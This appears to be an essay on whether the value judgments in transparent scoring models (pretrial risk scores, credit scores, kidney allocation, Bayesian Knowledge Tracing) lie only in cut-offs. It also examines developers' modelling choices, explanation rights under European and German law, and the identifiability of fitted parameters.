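The city also texts court-date reminders to people at every level, as the cut-off rule would recommend. A needless text does almost no harm, so C_false is tiny and the cut-off is close to zero. A needless detention hearing, and the jail time that may follow, does a person great harm, so a hearing should require a much higher probability.

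The New Orleans document does not name the people who chose the levels. In New Jersey the choices are easier to trace. By law, the Administrative Director of the Courts approves the risk instrument (New Jersey Courts, 2021). In April 2017 the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) passed on comments from police and prosecutors and asked the courts to modify both the PSA and the Decision-Making Framework, the state's version of the table. The courts' administrative office proposed changes to the release recommendations that year. In 2022 the legislature required court staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges, and the state Supreme Court adopted a revised framework in response (New Jersey Courts, 2022).

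The November 2024 version, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), has many steps besides the grid. For some serious charges, staff raise the grid's result by a level. If a defendant already had charges pending from two separate arrests at the time of the new offence, staff skip the grid and start from a recommendation against release. A pending charge can therefore count twice, once in the three points that the PSA's developers assigned it and again in a rule that New Jersey officials adopted. New Jersey voters who dislike that rule can complain to state officials.

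### The reply that a probability is a judgment too

Rudner anticipated the suggestion that scientists should stick to probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his position, and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal. He also conceded that ordinary science looks nothing like his account. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

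Philosophers still disagree about whether having a degree of confidence amounts to accepting anything. For published parameters, Rudner's view is stronger. Whether or not confidence counts as acceptance, a developer who releases a guess rate of 0.2 has stopped collecting data and put the number to use on students. Slater and Baker's simulations showed that a guess rate estimated from 25 students is much less precise than one estimated from 500. A developer who stops at 25 has decided that the larger errors are tolerable, and whether they are depends on how too much or too little practice affects students.

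Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that scientists make value judgments while justifying their ideas, well before they reach a final conclusion. Philosophers had tried to protect science from values by separating justification, where only reason and evidence should count, from discovery, where anything might influence a scientist. Douglas's best-known case concerns dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. As Betz recounts it, researchers had to choose a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and decide whether to assume that low doses are harmless or that harm shrinks in proportion to the dose. Depending on its direction, a mistake exposes the public to a poison or closes useful businesses. The researchers cannot pass all of these choices on to a regulator, because the regulator sees only the final results.

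Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, extends the argument to models that predict reoffending. He argues that building one requires trade-offs that reflect values, so these systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, asks whether even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to profit and career, could keep values out of a model. She starts from the fact that any finite set of data fits many different conclusions, so the engineer needs some further principle for choosing among them, such as a preference for simple models.

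Johnson uses the sleeping pill Ambien to argue that such preferences are not purely technical. In 1992, US regulators approved the pill at the same recommended dose for men and women, which was simpler and suited the people researchers had taken as typical. But women process the drug differently, and about two decades later researchers found that the dose prescribed to women was nearly twice what it should have been. Many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous.

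### One score, from arrest records to points

The PSA's new-arrest scale is a model that anyone can read. These arguments apply to at least five choices its developers had to make before a county could set any release level.

The developers chose arrests as the outcome to predict. Suppose 20 out of 100 released people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence before trial, and police arrest ten of them in the first neighbourhood but only five in the second. A model fitted to arrests will rate people from the first as twice as risky, and will assign higher risk to any factor that is more common there. Predicting convictions instead would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction. But offenders whom the police never caught would still count as law-abiding, and more of them live in the second neighbourhood. Choosing between arrests and convictions means deciding which distortion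 matters less, and whether an arrest without a conviction should count against anyone. A New Jersey Courts brochure describes the PSA's factors, which include pending charges and prior convictions, as "bias-free". A clerk may add them up without bias, but the policing that produced the records may still have been biased.

The scale's follow-up period lasts until the case ends. Suppose a released person has a 3% chance of arrest each month. The total risk is 8.7% over a three-month case and 31% over a twelve-month case. A defendant with the same monthly risk therefore has a higher total risk in a slow court, and data from slow courts will make factors common among defendants there look more dangerous.

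There is no record of whether detained people would have been arrested again if released. Suppose 100 people have the same risk factors, and judges release 60, of whom 18 (30%) are arrested again. If half of the other 40 would also have been arrested, the true rate for the group is 38%. If a fifth would have been, it is 26%. The higher rate is more likely if judges detained people for good reasons that do not appear in the file, and the lower one if they were too cautious. Betz's scientist would report "26% to 38%". The PSA gives a single score, so its developers had to assume how often detained people would have been arrested.

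The developers rounded each weight to whole points, much as designers of BKT cap the guess and slip rates. If they had given a pending charge two points, the shoplifter would have six points in total, which would lead to a new-arrest score of 4 and the lowest level of supervision in Calaveras County. Rounding makes the scores somewhat less precise for people near a boundary.

Fitting a model means choosing the weights that minimize its errors on past cases, so someone has to decide how to measure error. Suppose a model gives a man a 1% risk of arrest, and the police then arrest him. Squared error gives a penalty of 0.99², or 0.98. The logarithmic measure, which is standard in logistic regression, gives −ln(0.01), or 4.6. If the forecast had been 10%, the squared penalty would be about a sixth smaller and the logarithmic penalty would be half as large. The logarithmic measure therefore penalizes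 very low forecasts more heavily when they turn out wrong. Johnson argues that developers want the measure of error to approximate the real losses from bad predictions, and that those losses depend on what people value.

The last of these choices, the measure of fit, matters least when data are plentiful and the model is flexible, because both measures then lead to the same probabilities. A table of nine factors with whole-number points is not flexible enough to fit everyone well, so the measure of fit affects whose forecasts will be inaccurate.

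### What each view has to concede

Defenders of the first view can point to New Jersey, where judges, legislators and prosecutors have openly fought over the table while the points stayed the same. But they have to concede that a cut-off cannot fix every problem in the score, because moving it changes how many people fall on each side but leaves them in the same order. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of arrest and a 12% chance of conviction, and another has 25% and 15%. An official who cares about convictions should worry more about the second, but if the score is fitted to arrests, no cut-off will let her treat the second more strictly than the first.

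The PSA also falls short of the separation that Jeffrey described. It outputs a score from 1 to 6 rather than a probability. Its developers chose the point totals that separate one score from the next and the four-point threshold for the violence flag. Some cut-offs are therefore built into the model, and the local officials who are supposed to supply the values may not change them. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientific advisers must put their results into a form policymakers can use and cannot do so without making value judgments. The PSA's developers made such a judgment when they reduced 14 possible totals to six scores.

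Officials often lack the facts they would need, too. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's guide, a jurisdiction adopting the PSA does not yet know its own failure rate at any score. The right cut-off also depends on whether the intervention works. Suppose officials count a missed hearing as five units of harm and supervising anyone as one. If supervision always worked, supervising a person who would otherwise have missed court would prevent five units of harm, so the cut-off would be 1/5, or 20%. If it worked two times in five, it would prevent two units on average, and the same values would give a cut-off of 1/2, or 50%. The guide also reports that studies have not found that pretrial monitoring reduces arrests. If monitoring has no effect on arrests, no risk of arrest is high enough to justify it.

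Judges also do not always treat a score as one input among many. The guide cites a study in which judges usually followed the local table. Johnson cites research in which risk scores influenced judges' rulings, often with wider sentencing gaps for people from marginalised groups.

Johnson, who holds the second view, allows that values might play no part in the narrow task of updating a probability on fixed evidence, though she thinks a program confined to that task would be of little use. BKT's update after a right answer is an example of this task. Once someone has set the guess rate, the slip rate and the starting estimate, Bayes' theorem fixes the new estimate, so a teacher who dislikes the result can dispute the inputs but not the calculation.

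Douglas's claim that a judgment about uncertainty is always a moral one also seems too strong. She argues that a scientist who hedges must still decide whether the hedge is accurate enough. Betz replies that some hedges are so weak that no practical doubt remains, and "we could not observe the people whom judges detained" is surely one of them. In practice the two views are closer than they sound because, as Betz notes, Douglas favours reporting what follows from each set of value assumptions, which is one of the hedges he recommends.

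A harder problem for the second view is that it can justify too much. If values may legitimately shape how a developer fits a model, a company could cite its own values when it tunes a score to please a customer. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that philosophers who let values into the justification of findings must also accept some of the practices behind science's replication crisis, such as bias towards whoever founded or funded the work. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, proposes keeping the influence of values to a minimum without claiming to remove it. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning but leaves open which values are legitimate. On the evidence of the PSA, the second view is right that values enter before the cut-off, but it does not yet give an overseer a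 way to tell acceptable values from unacceptable ones.

### Expressing a value and having consequences

Some writers on the second side see that a choice affects people and conclude too quickly that it expresses a value. Betz gives the counterexample of a scientist who faces an arbitrary choice and could make it by rolling a die. The result may matter a great deal to someone, but it is hard to say which moral view the scientist would be committed to by rolling the die.

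The PSA's developers similarly estimated the weights from about half of their records. A different half might have produced a weight of 2.6 instead of 2.4, which would have been rounded to three points instead of two for everyone with that factor. The change would have had consequences, but it would not have reflected anyone's opinion about defendants.

One test of whether a choice involves a value is whether two developers who agree on every fact, but disagree about which mistakes are worse or who should bear them, would have reason to choose differently. They would have no reason to prefer different halves of the records, but they might well differ over whether to use arrests or convictions, or over how much precision to give up for easier scoring. The follow-up period is less clear, because stopping when the case ends matches the decision in front of the judge, and a developer could choose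 it without thinking about slow courts.

However, people can make a value judgment without being aware of it. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. They went ahead, so they treated some level of risk as acceptable. Similarly, a developer who picks arrests as the outcome to predict because the data are easy to get may not intend any judgment about unproven charges. If a defence lawyer then objects and the developer keeps the outcome anyway, convenience no longer fully explains the choice.

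The two kinds of choice need different checks. An overseer can check the split of the records by asking the developer to refit the model on the other half and count how many people's scores change. Refitting the model to convictions would also show whose scores change, but someone would still have to argue for predicting one outcome over the other.

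## The view that overseers need reasons and a way to object

Developers of transparent models rarely have to defend such choices in public. On another view of what overseers need, they should have to, because publishing a formula doesn't give the developers' reasons for it. A defendant who reads the PSA's table learns that a pending charge adds three points. To dispute those points, he needs to know why the developers counted untried charges at all, and he needs an official who must hear his objection and can act on it.

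### Rules that people can follow but cannot make sense of

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who work on law and information science, argue for this view in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They separate two complaints that critics of algorithms often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow how it gets from the inputs to a result, and nonintuitive if they can follow it but cannot see why the rule makes sense.

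Suppose a lender finds that people who apply after midnight default more often, and its scorecard takes 15 points off applications made then. Anyone can apply this rule without knowing why the pattern exists. It might be because people in financial trouble apply in a hurry, or because many hospital and warehouse staff work nights and have irregular pay. If shift work explains it, the rule penalises night nurses with steady pay, and the lender would do better to ask applicants about their pay.

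Simplifying a model solves only the problem of inscrutability. Selbst and Barocas think many people who ask for an explanation hope to judge a rule by intuition, keeping it only if it makes sense to them. Intuition can mislead them, because a strange pattern may be real, like the lower death rate of asthma patients in Lipton's pneumonia example, and a good story can make an unfair rule look reasonable. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to record how they built the model, including which alternatives they rejected and why. An overseer could then assess the midnight rule without guessing its purpose.

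None of this counts against readable formulas, since a critic has to find the 15 points before she can ask about them.

### Disclosure without power

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by the media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. Several apply even to a points table. Disclosure does little if nobody has the power to make the owner respond. An owner can also release so much material that readers miss the important part. And because systems change, an explanation may describe a version no longer in use.

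Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and code, not just the code. With the PSA, police decide whom to arrest, court staff apply the rules on missed hearings, and local officials decide what a score leads to. A defendant may have a complaint about any of these steps, though the points table is the easiest part of the arrangement to publish.

### The interest in speaking up for oneself

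The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the view a moral basis in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). People cannot easily opt out of courts, schools or the credit system, which have a good deal of power over them. They therefore have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers. People need to know the rules before a decision so that they can plan, and to find out afterwards whether someone made a mistake or applied an unfair rule so that they can hold the institution to account.

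Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to both causal and normative explanations. A causal explanation gives the rule and the facts about a person that led to a result, and a normative explanation gives the intended justification for the rule. She accepts that providing these explanations imposes burdens, but argues that the interest they protect is important enough to make those burdens tolerable.

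A causal explanation may not be enough for the student whose BKT estimate fell from 0.5 to 0.20 after she asked for a hint. If she learns only that a hint counts as a wrong answer, her sensible response is to stop asking for help. If the developer also explains that a hint leaves the software with no evidence that she could have answered alone, her teacher can object that the software should ignore that question instead of counting it against her.

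### European law after Dun & Bradstreet

European law has adopted part of this view. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated company decisions that seriously affect a person, and gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case Dun & Bradstreet Austria, explains what this right means in practice.

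An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing too low. The Court held that whoever is responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. The Court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

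A lender with a scorecard could easily follow that suggestion. Suppose the scorecard deducts 20 points for less than a year in a job and none for one to five years, and the cut-off is 580. A man with eight months in his job scores 570. The lender tells him that with a year in the job he would have scored 590 and got the loan. He can now wait four months, or object if the lender has his start date wrong.

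He still doesn't know why a short time in a job lowers a score by 20 points, or why the lender set the cut-off at 580. The Court did not require companies to justify their weights, their cut-offs or the outcome they chose to predict. In Vredenburgh's terms, the ruling entitles people to a causal explanation but not a normative one.

### The German SCHUFA ruling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, applied these principles on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the main case. In October 2023 a man received a letter with a table of all the scores that the credit bureau SCHUFA had sent its customers about him in the previous twelve months. For enquiries from a single bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference.

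He sued for an explanation of how his score was calculated. A court in Chemnitz rejected that claim, but the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the criteria that influenced his score most, and how informative the score was. The Federal Court overturned the order. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, reports that the court partly set aside the judgments in four parallel cases and sent all four back.

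The Federal Court ruled that a credit bureau owes the fuller explanation only if another business relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, rejecting the Dresden judges' view that it was irrelevant whether the score had affected the man. His letter also contained a "basic score" of 20.22%, which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and sends to nobody else. The Dresden court now has to determine whether that is true. If so, he has no right to an explanation of the basic score.

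A rejected customer can hardly prove what happened inside a bank, yet earlier courts often asked for such proof. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), an order from the Munich appeal court, required a claimant who wanted to stop automated scoring to show specifically that a business had relied wholly or largely on his score. The Federal Court made the claimant's task much easier. If a claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a company his score and that the company, or an affiliate, decided against him at around the same time, judges will presume that the score was decisive. SCHUFA then has to rebut that presumption, and it can't do so just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves.

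Where a bureau does owe the explanation, SCHUFA's letter from 2023 would not be enough. The letter listed types of data and graded each on a scale of plus and minus signs. According to Pfitzer, a bureau must explain the criteria behind such grades, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and any obvious puzzles, such as scores that differ widely. It does not have to supply a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

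The Federal Court found "most strongly" and "informative value" too vague for a court order, so the claimant gets a chance to reword his requests. It also held that the GDPR does not give anyone a right to learn how scientifically sound a score is. A claimant may therefore learn how heavily SCHUFA weighs late payments, but not how well the score predicts default.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people can demand the fuller explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Someone who wants to examine the system before it does harm cannot use this right. The case also supports Ananny and Crawford's point about time, because three years after the man got his letter, SCHUFA was already replacing the model he had asked about.

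### Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act

The new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, contains the text the committee recommended in April and its reasons.

The provision allows automated scoring on certain conditions. The maker of a score may not use a person's age, sex, name or address, data from social networks, bank transactions, or specially protected data such as health records. The provision also limits which unpaid debts a credit bureau may count. For example, if there is no court judgment and the debtor has not admitted the debt, the creditor can usually report it only after two written reminders and a warning, and only if the debtor has not disputed it, so an objection can keep the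 debt out of the model.

The previous law allowed a score to include addresses as long as it did not rest on addresses alone. The committee excluded them because it thought this rule took too little account of discrimination and was easy to get round. It excluded bank transactions because they reveal so much about how people live.

This is close to what Vredenburgh asks for, but the reasons concern the data that scorers must leave out. For other data, the provision requires only that a recognised statistical method shows the data to be relevant to the prediction. Age would often meet that requirement, as it did when the PSA's developers chose their nine factors, but the committee barred it anyway.

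On request, the maker of a score must tell a person:

- which of his data and which criteria it used;
- the relative weights of the criteria that influence the score most;
- how informative his particular score is;
- which scores it produced and who received them.

It must keep the necessary information for a year, much less time than the SCHUFA claimant spent in court. People can also contest a decision based on the score, give their side, and have a human decide.

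Two of these duties are worded with the same expressions that the Federal Court found too vague. The committee clarifies "informative value" a little in its reasons, where it suggests giving a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score separates people who pay from people who don't, and comparing the person's score with those of other parts of the population. An applicant could learn from this that a score is a weak predictor, which the GDPR alone would not entitle him to know. He would still not learn why the bureau weights late payments as it does.

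In *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of German data protection authorities, limits the provision's direct application to automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. The conference adds that companies that justify other scoring by their legitimate interests should still consider the reasoning behind the lists of excluded data and debts. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a person can use the new right before anyone has turned them down.

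### American notices and the EU's AI Act

American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It must state a true reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how his car relates to repaying a loan. The rules thus allow for reasons that are nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense, and don't require lenders to explain them.

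An American applicant does not have to show that a score was decisive. A German applicant has to ask for an explanation, but can get relative weights and a decision by a human being, neither of which Regulation B provides. Americans can dispute errors in their credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That helps someone whose report lists a debt he never had, but not someone who thinks the model gives a real debt too much weight.

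Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) also gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk uses, including credit scoring, even when a human makes the final decision. The Act set August 2026 as its general starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many duties for high-risk systems. A simple scorecard might fall outside the Act, because Commission guidelines from 2025 treat some uses of linear and logistic regression as too basic to count as AI.

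### Ten years of argument over a kidney formula

Notices and lawsuits help people only after someone else has chosen the numbers. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how people argued about a formula before it took effect. A national points system ranks American patients for kidneys from deceased donors, and in the early 2000s a patient's rank depended heavily on time spent waiting. A committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, made up largely of transplant professionals, wanted to get more years of life from the available organs.

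It first proposed relying on a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT. This was the number of years a patient could expect to live with a new kidney minus the number without one. Each year on dialysis counted as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant, which reflects a judgment about the quality of life on dialysis. Suppose a 35-year-old can expect 20 years with a transplant or 10 on dialysis, and a 65-year-old can expect 9 years with a transplant or 4 on dialysis. Their results are 20 − 8 = 12 and 9 − 3.2 = 5.8. On this measure alone, the younger patient comes first however long the older one has waited.

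The committee presented the idea at a public forum in Dallas in 2007, where patients and doctors spoke. Critics said that older patients would lose out and that doctors could not predict survival accurately enough. The committee eventually dropped LYFT. In 2011 it suggested giving most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but it dropped that plan too after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination.

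The network's board approved a compromise in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014, about a decade after the work began. The best 20% of kidneys went first to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival, estimated from their age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Waiting time, which earned one point a year, remained important for everyone else. But the network now counted it from when a patient began dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. This helped patients whose doctors had referred them late, and many of these patients were Black.

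The new formula also changed the points for patients whose antibodies make most kidneys unsuitable for them. Under the old system, patients incompatible with at least 80% of donors got four extra points. Under the new one, a patient incompatible with 99% got about 50, as many as for 50 years on the waiting list. Someone who saw only the table might think this was a mistake unless they knew that such a patient can accept only about one kidney in a hundred and, if he misses one, may wait years for another.

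Robinson credits the process with four useful practices: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. Simulations forecast how each proposal would affect patients of different ages and races, so people could argue about the likely results as well as principles.

He acknowledges the limits. Professionals did most of the talking, and few patients could follow a committee for years. The debate about ranking people on the list also drew attention away from those who never got onto it. The race multiplier in kidney function estimates stayed in use throughout. Transplantation is also an unusually favourable setting because it has a permanent national body and good records of patient outcomes.

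### Cost, gaming, secrecy and organised interests

Few institutions can spend ten years on a formula. A tutoring company that teaches 500 skills has 2,000 BKT parameters and could not hold a hearing on each. But it could give reasons for the few choices that affect all of them, such as the cap on guess rates, the mastery cut-off and the treatment of hints.

Individual rights to object look much cheaper. The Bundestag committee expected section 37a to cost the dozen or so affected companies a total of €346,000 a year, plus €131,000 at the start. About half of the annual sum pays for handling 20,000 objections, each taking 15 minutes of staff time, or €8.50. The 20,000 is a rough guess that assumes one in twenty people with an unfavourable result will object. The estimate is also low because 15 minutes is enough time for a clerk to look up a file and write a letter, but not for anyone to reconsider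 a weight.

Lenders worry that people who know the rules will game them. If a lender tells the man with eight months in his job that he needs twelve, he may lie about his start date next time. This risk comes from disclosing the rule, and explaining why the lender counts time in a job would add little to it. The objection therefore counts more against disclosing the formula than against a duty to give reasons.

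Companies also object that explanations expose trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. It also held that national law may not automatically exclude the right to an explanation when a trade secret is at stake. Germany's Federal Court likewise rejected a blanket claim of secrecy from SCHUFA.

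The Court's suggestion about different data would also make it harder to use the narrow explanations that Zhong, Chen and Rudin propose. A lender that followed it would have to tell the 20-year-old with a low income that turning 21 would not get him a loan. Even so, a judge may see weights that the applicant never sees, and the applicant then depends on the judge to notice what is wrong with them.

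Letting people challenge a formula favours those with the time and money to do it. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, criticised the planned ban on using addresses in scores. Retailers lobbied against it too, according to Handelsverband Deutschland's *Verbesserung der Regelungen zum Scoring im Entwurf für einen § 37a BDSG* (2026), an entry in the official lobby register. The parliamentary committee also heard from the federation of consumer organisations, and the committee's text kept the ban despite the industry's objections.

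Defendants awaiting trial seldom have a national federation to speak for them, and an open meeting would not help them much unless someone paid for their time and helped them with the numbers. Supporters of hearings can point out that private choices favour insiders even more, since defendants have no say when developers set the points among themselves.

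## Do the data settle the fitted numbers?

Suppose a tutoring company publishes a guess rate of 0.2 for adding fractions, and a teacher objects that it is too low. If the company can show that only 0.2 fits a million student answers, she has little left to dispute except the mastery cut-off. But if several guess rates fit the answers equally well, someone at the company chose 0.2, and she can ask why. The more firmly the data fix a model's parameters, the stronger the case that value judgments enter only at the cut-off.

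Developers can't observe knowledge itself, so they usually fit the four BKT parameters by searching for the values that best match students' past answers.

### Three models with one average curve

Beck and Chang (2007) argued in *Identifiability* that the search has no single answer. They compared three BKT models, each with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05.

| | No-guessing model | 30%-guess model | Reading Tutor model |
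|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess rate | 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The last model resembles those used in Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud. The guess rate is high because the tutor's speech recogniser often marks misread words as correct.

All three models predict that about 53% of first answers will be right. In the no-guessing model, only students who know the skill can answer correctly, which gives 0.56 × 0.95 = 0.53. In the Reading Tutor model, almost nobody knows the skill and nearly all the right answers are guesses, which gives 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.53 = 0.53. The models' predictions remain similar as students practise, even though their estimates of what students know differ widely.

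| Practice opportunities so far | Right answers (all three models) | Students who know the skill: no-guessing | 30%-guess | Reading Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 56% | 36% | 1% |
| 5 | 70% | 74% | 62% | 42% |
| 10 | 80% | 85% | 78% | 65% |
| 15 | 86% | 91% | 87% | 80% |

Average knowledge reaches 0.95 after 21 opportunities in the no-guessing model, 25 in the 30%-guess model and 29 in the Reading Tutor model. Beck and Chang report 24 for the no-guessing model and 32 for the Reading Tutor model, which don't match the formula but are also eight apart.

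Van de Sande worked out why the curves coincide. After j practice opportunities, the average share of right answers is:

share right = (1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)^j

The guess rate and initial knowledge appear only in the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀). That product is 0.95 × 0.44 for the no-guessing model and 0.65 × 0.64 for the 30%-guess model, both about 0.42. A developer can therefore raise the guess rate, lower initial knowledge to compensate, and get the same curve. Beck and Chang pointed out that the fitted values then depend on how the fitting software searches. They concluded that even large quantities of student answers were not enough to estimate the model properly.

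### What the average leaves out

Ten years later, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) showed in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that this conclusion was wrong. BKT is a hidden Markov model, and they used an existing result about these models to show that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions, meaning that only one set of parameters fits when there is enough data.

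An average curve doesn't show which student gave which answers. In the no-guessing model, a right first answer proves that the student knows the skill, so the second answer will be right 95% of the time. The probability of a right first answer is about 0.53, which makes the probability of two right answers in a row about 0.51. In the Reading Tutor model, a right first answer is probably a lucky guess, and the next one has only a 58% chance of being right, so the probability of two in a row is 0.31. In the 30%-guess model, it is 0.40.

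Among 1,000 students, the three models predict that about 505, 395 and 309 will get the first two questions right. Chance would typically move each count by about 15, so a developer with data on this many students could easily tell which model was closest.

Van de Sande likewise found that all four parameters matter once the software updates its estimate for each student, if the data contain both right and wrong answers. The guess rate affects the update differently after a right answer than after a wrong one, so no change to the other parameters can cancel a change to the guess rate in both cases. He recommended fitting the model to each student's sequence of answers instead of to the class average.

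A company that fitted the average could have ended up with any of the three models, and the number of questions its students had to answer would have depended on which one. With a mastery cut-off of 0.95, a student who gets everything right needs one question under the no-guessing model, three under the 30%-guess model and eight under the Reading Tutor model. In the no-guessing model, one right answer raises the estimate to 1, and later mistakes cannot lower it.

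Identifiability is a claim about unlimited data, but developers have limited data. *StanBKT* includes a demonstration with 100 simulated students and up to 30 questions each, using a version of BKT that allows forgetting. The fitted guess rate was 0.091, close to the true value of 0.10, but the fitted forgetting rate was 0.022, more than twice the true value of 0.01.

The usual fitting algorithm can also fail. It improves an initial set of values step by step and may stop at a set that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro warn in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* that this can produce very different parameters. Developers can reduce both problems by collecting more answers and starting the search from many points. Neither step requires a judgment about students' interests, except perhaps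 in deciding how much effort the work deserves.

### Parameters that contradict their names

Doroudi and Brunskill use the term "semantic model degeneracy" for the problem that a model's best-fitting parameters may be inconsistent with the ideas behind the model. They argued that people had confused this problem with identifiability. More answers of the same kind do not help, because they only make the misleading values more precise.

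If the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1, then under the model, students who lack a skill are more likely to answer correctly than students who have it. With a guess rate of 0.6 and a slip rate of 0.5, a right answer lowers the estimate of a student's knowledge from 0.50 to 0.45 before the learning step. Van de Sande notes that such values can be the best fit to a class average if students do well at first and worse later. That might happen if a course puts its easy questions first.

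Other cases are harder to spot. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated students who learn gradually, becoming slightly more likely to answer correctly with each question. A student of average ability with the higher of the two learning rates started with a 13% chance of a right answer and reached 50% by the twentieth question. When they fitted BKT to 200 such students at a time, the estimated slip rate was between 0.41 and 0.45.

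The simulated students improved slowly and had no separate state of knowing the skill, so none of them could know it and slip. BKT, however, allows only two levels of success, one for students who lack the skill and one for students who have it. To match the simulated students, the fitting procedure set the upper level at 55% to 59%, and the gap between that and 100% became the slip rate. Taken literally, that rate means that students who know the skill get it wrong more than four times in ten. When the software declared mastery, the simulated students still had on average only a 45% to 60% chance of answering a question correctly.

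A parameter's name matters when other software relies on it. *StanBKT* mentions tutoring systems that use slip and guess parameters to personalise feedback. If such a system treated errors from a half-learned skill as carelessness, it might tell a student to check her work when she needed another lesson.

Forgetting rates can be misleading too, as Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, found with a readable model of their own. In their model, practice raises a student's mastery of a topic and forgetting lowers it, so under steady practice mastery settles at:

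long-run mastery = practice gain / (practice gain + forgetting rate)

With a practice gain of 0.3, a forgetting rate of 0.1 gives 75% and a rate of 0.2 gives 60%. If students answer fewer questions correctly on one topic, the fitting procedure can match this by raising that topic's forgetting rate, even if students find the topic hard but don't forget it.

Kostanian and Beklaryan fitted the model to records of 25,000 online learners covering 39 topics. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the topics' difficulty, where 1 would mean the same order. Researchers often accept a correlation like this as evidence that a parameter measures what its name suggests. Kostanian and Beklaryan then shuffled the order of each learner's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting, and the correlation hardly changed. When they simulated answers in which every topic had the same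 forgetting rate, the fitted rates still differed between topics and had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty.

The learners did forget, answering 75% of questions correctly when they had last practised less than an hour before and 59% after more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of the answers came after a gap of a day or more, so these answers had little weight in the fit, and adding more data from the same kind of learner would not have changed that.

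Kostanian and Beklaryan suggest adding scheduled breaks and blocks of practice on a single topic to a live course, which could supply the missing information. In a simulation designed this way, the fitted rates were loosely related to the true ones. True rates between 0.01 and 0.2 were estimated at between 0.044 and 0.073. The researchers had also chosen conditions in which forgetting was easy to see. A school that followed their advice would have to decide how far to arrange its pupils' practice for the sake of measurement.

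### Limits on guess and slip

Developers usually deal with implausible parameters by forbidding them. They disagree about where to set the limits, and in *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning*, Gweon, Lee and colleagues (2016) considered it unclear how to deal with such problems at all. *KT Learning Lab 1* lists several proposals. Joseph Beck would require only that guess and slip sum to less than 1. Baker, Corbett and Aleven would keep each below 0.5 because they think higher rates make no sense. *StanBKT* builds the same 0.5 limits into its software, and other developers have capped slip at 0.1 or 0.3.

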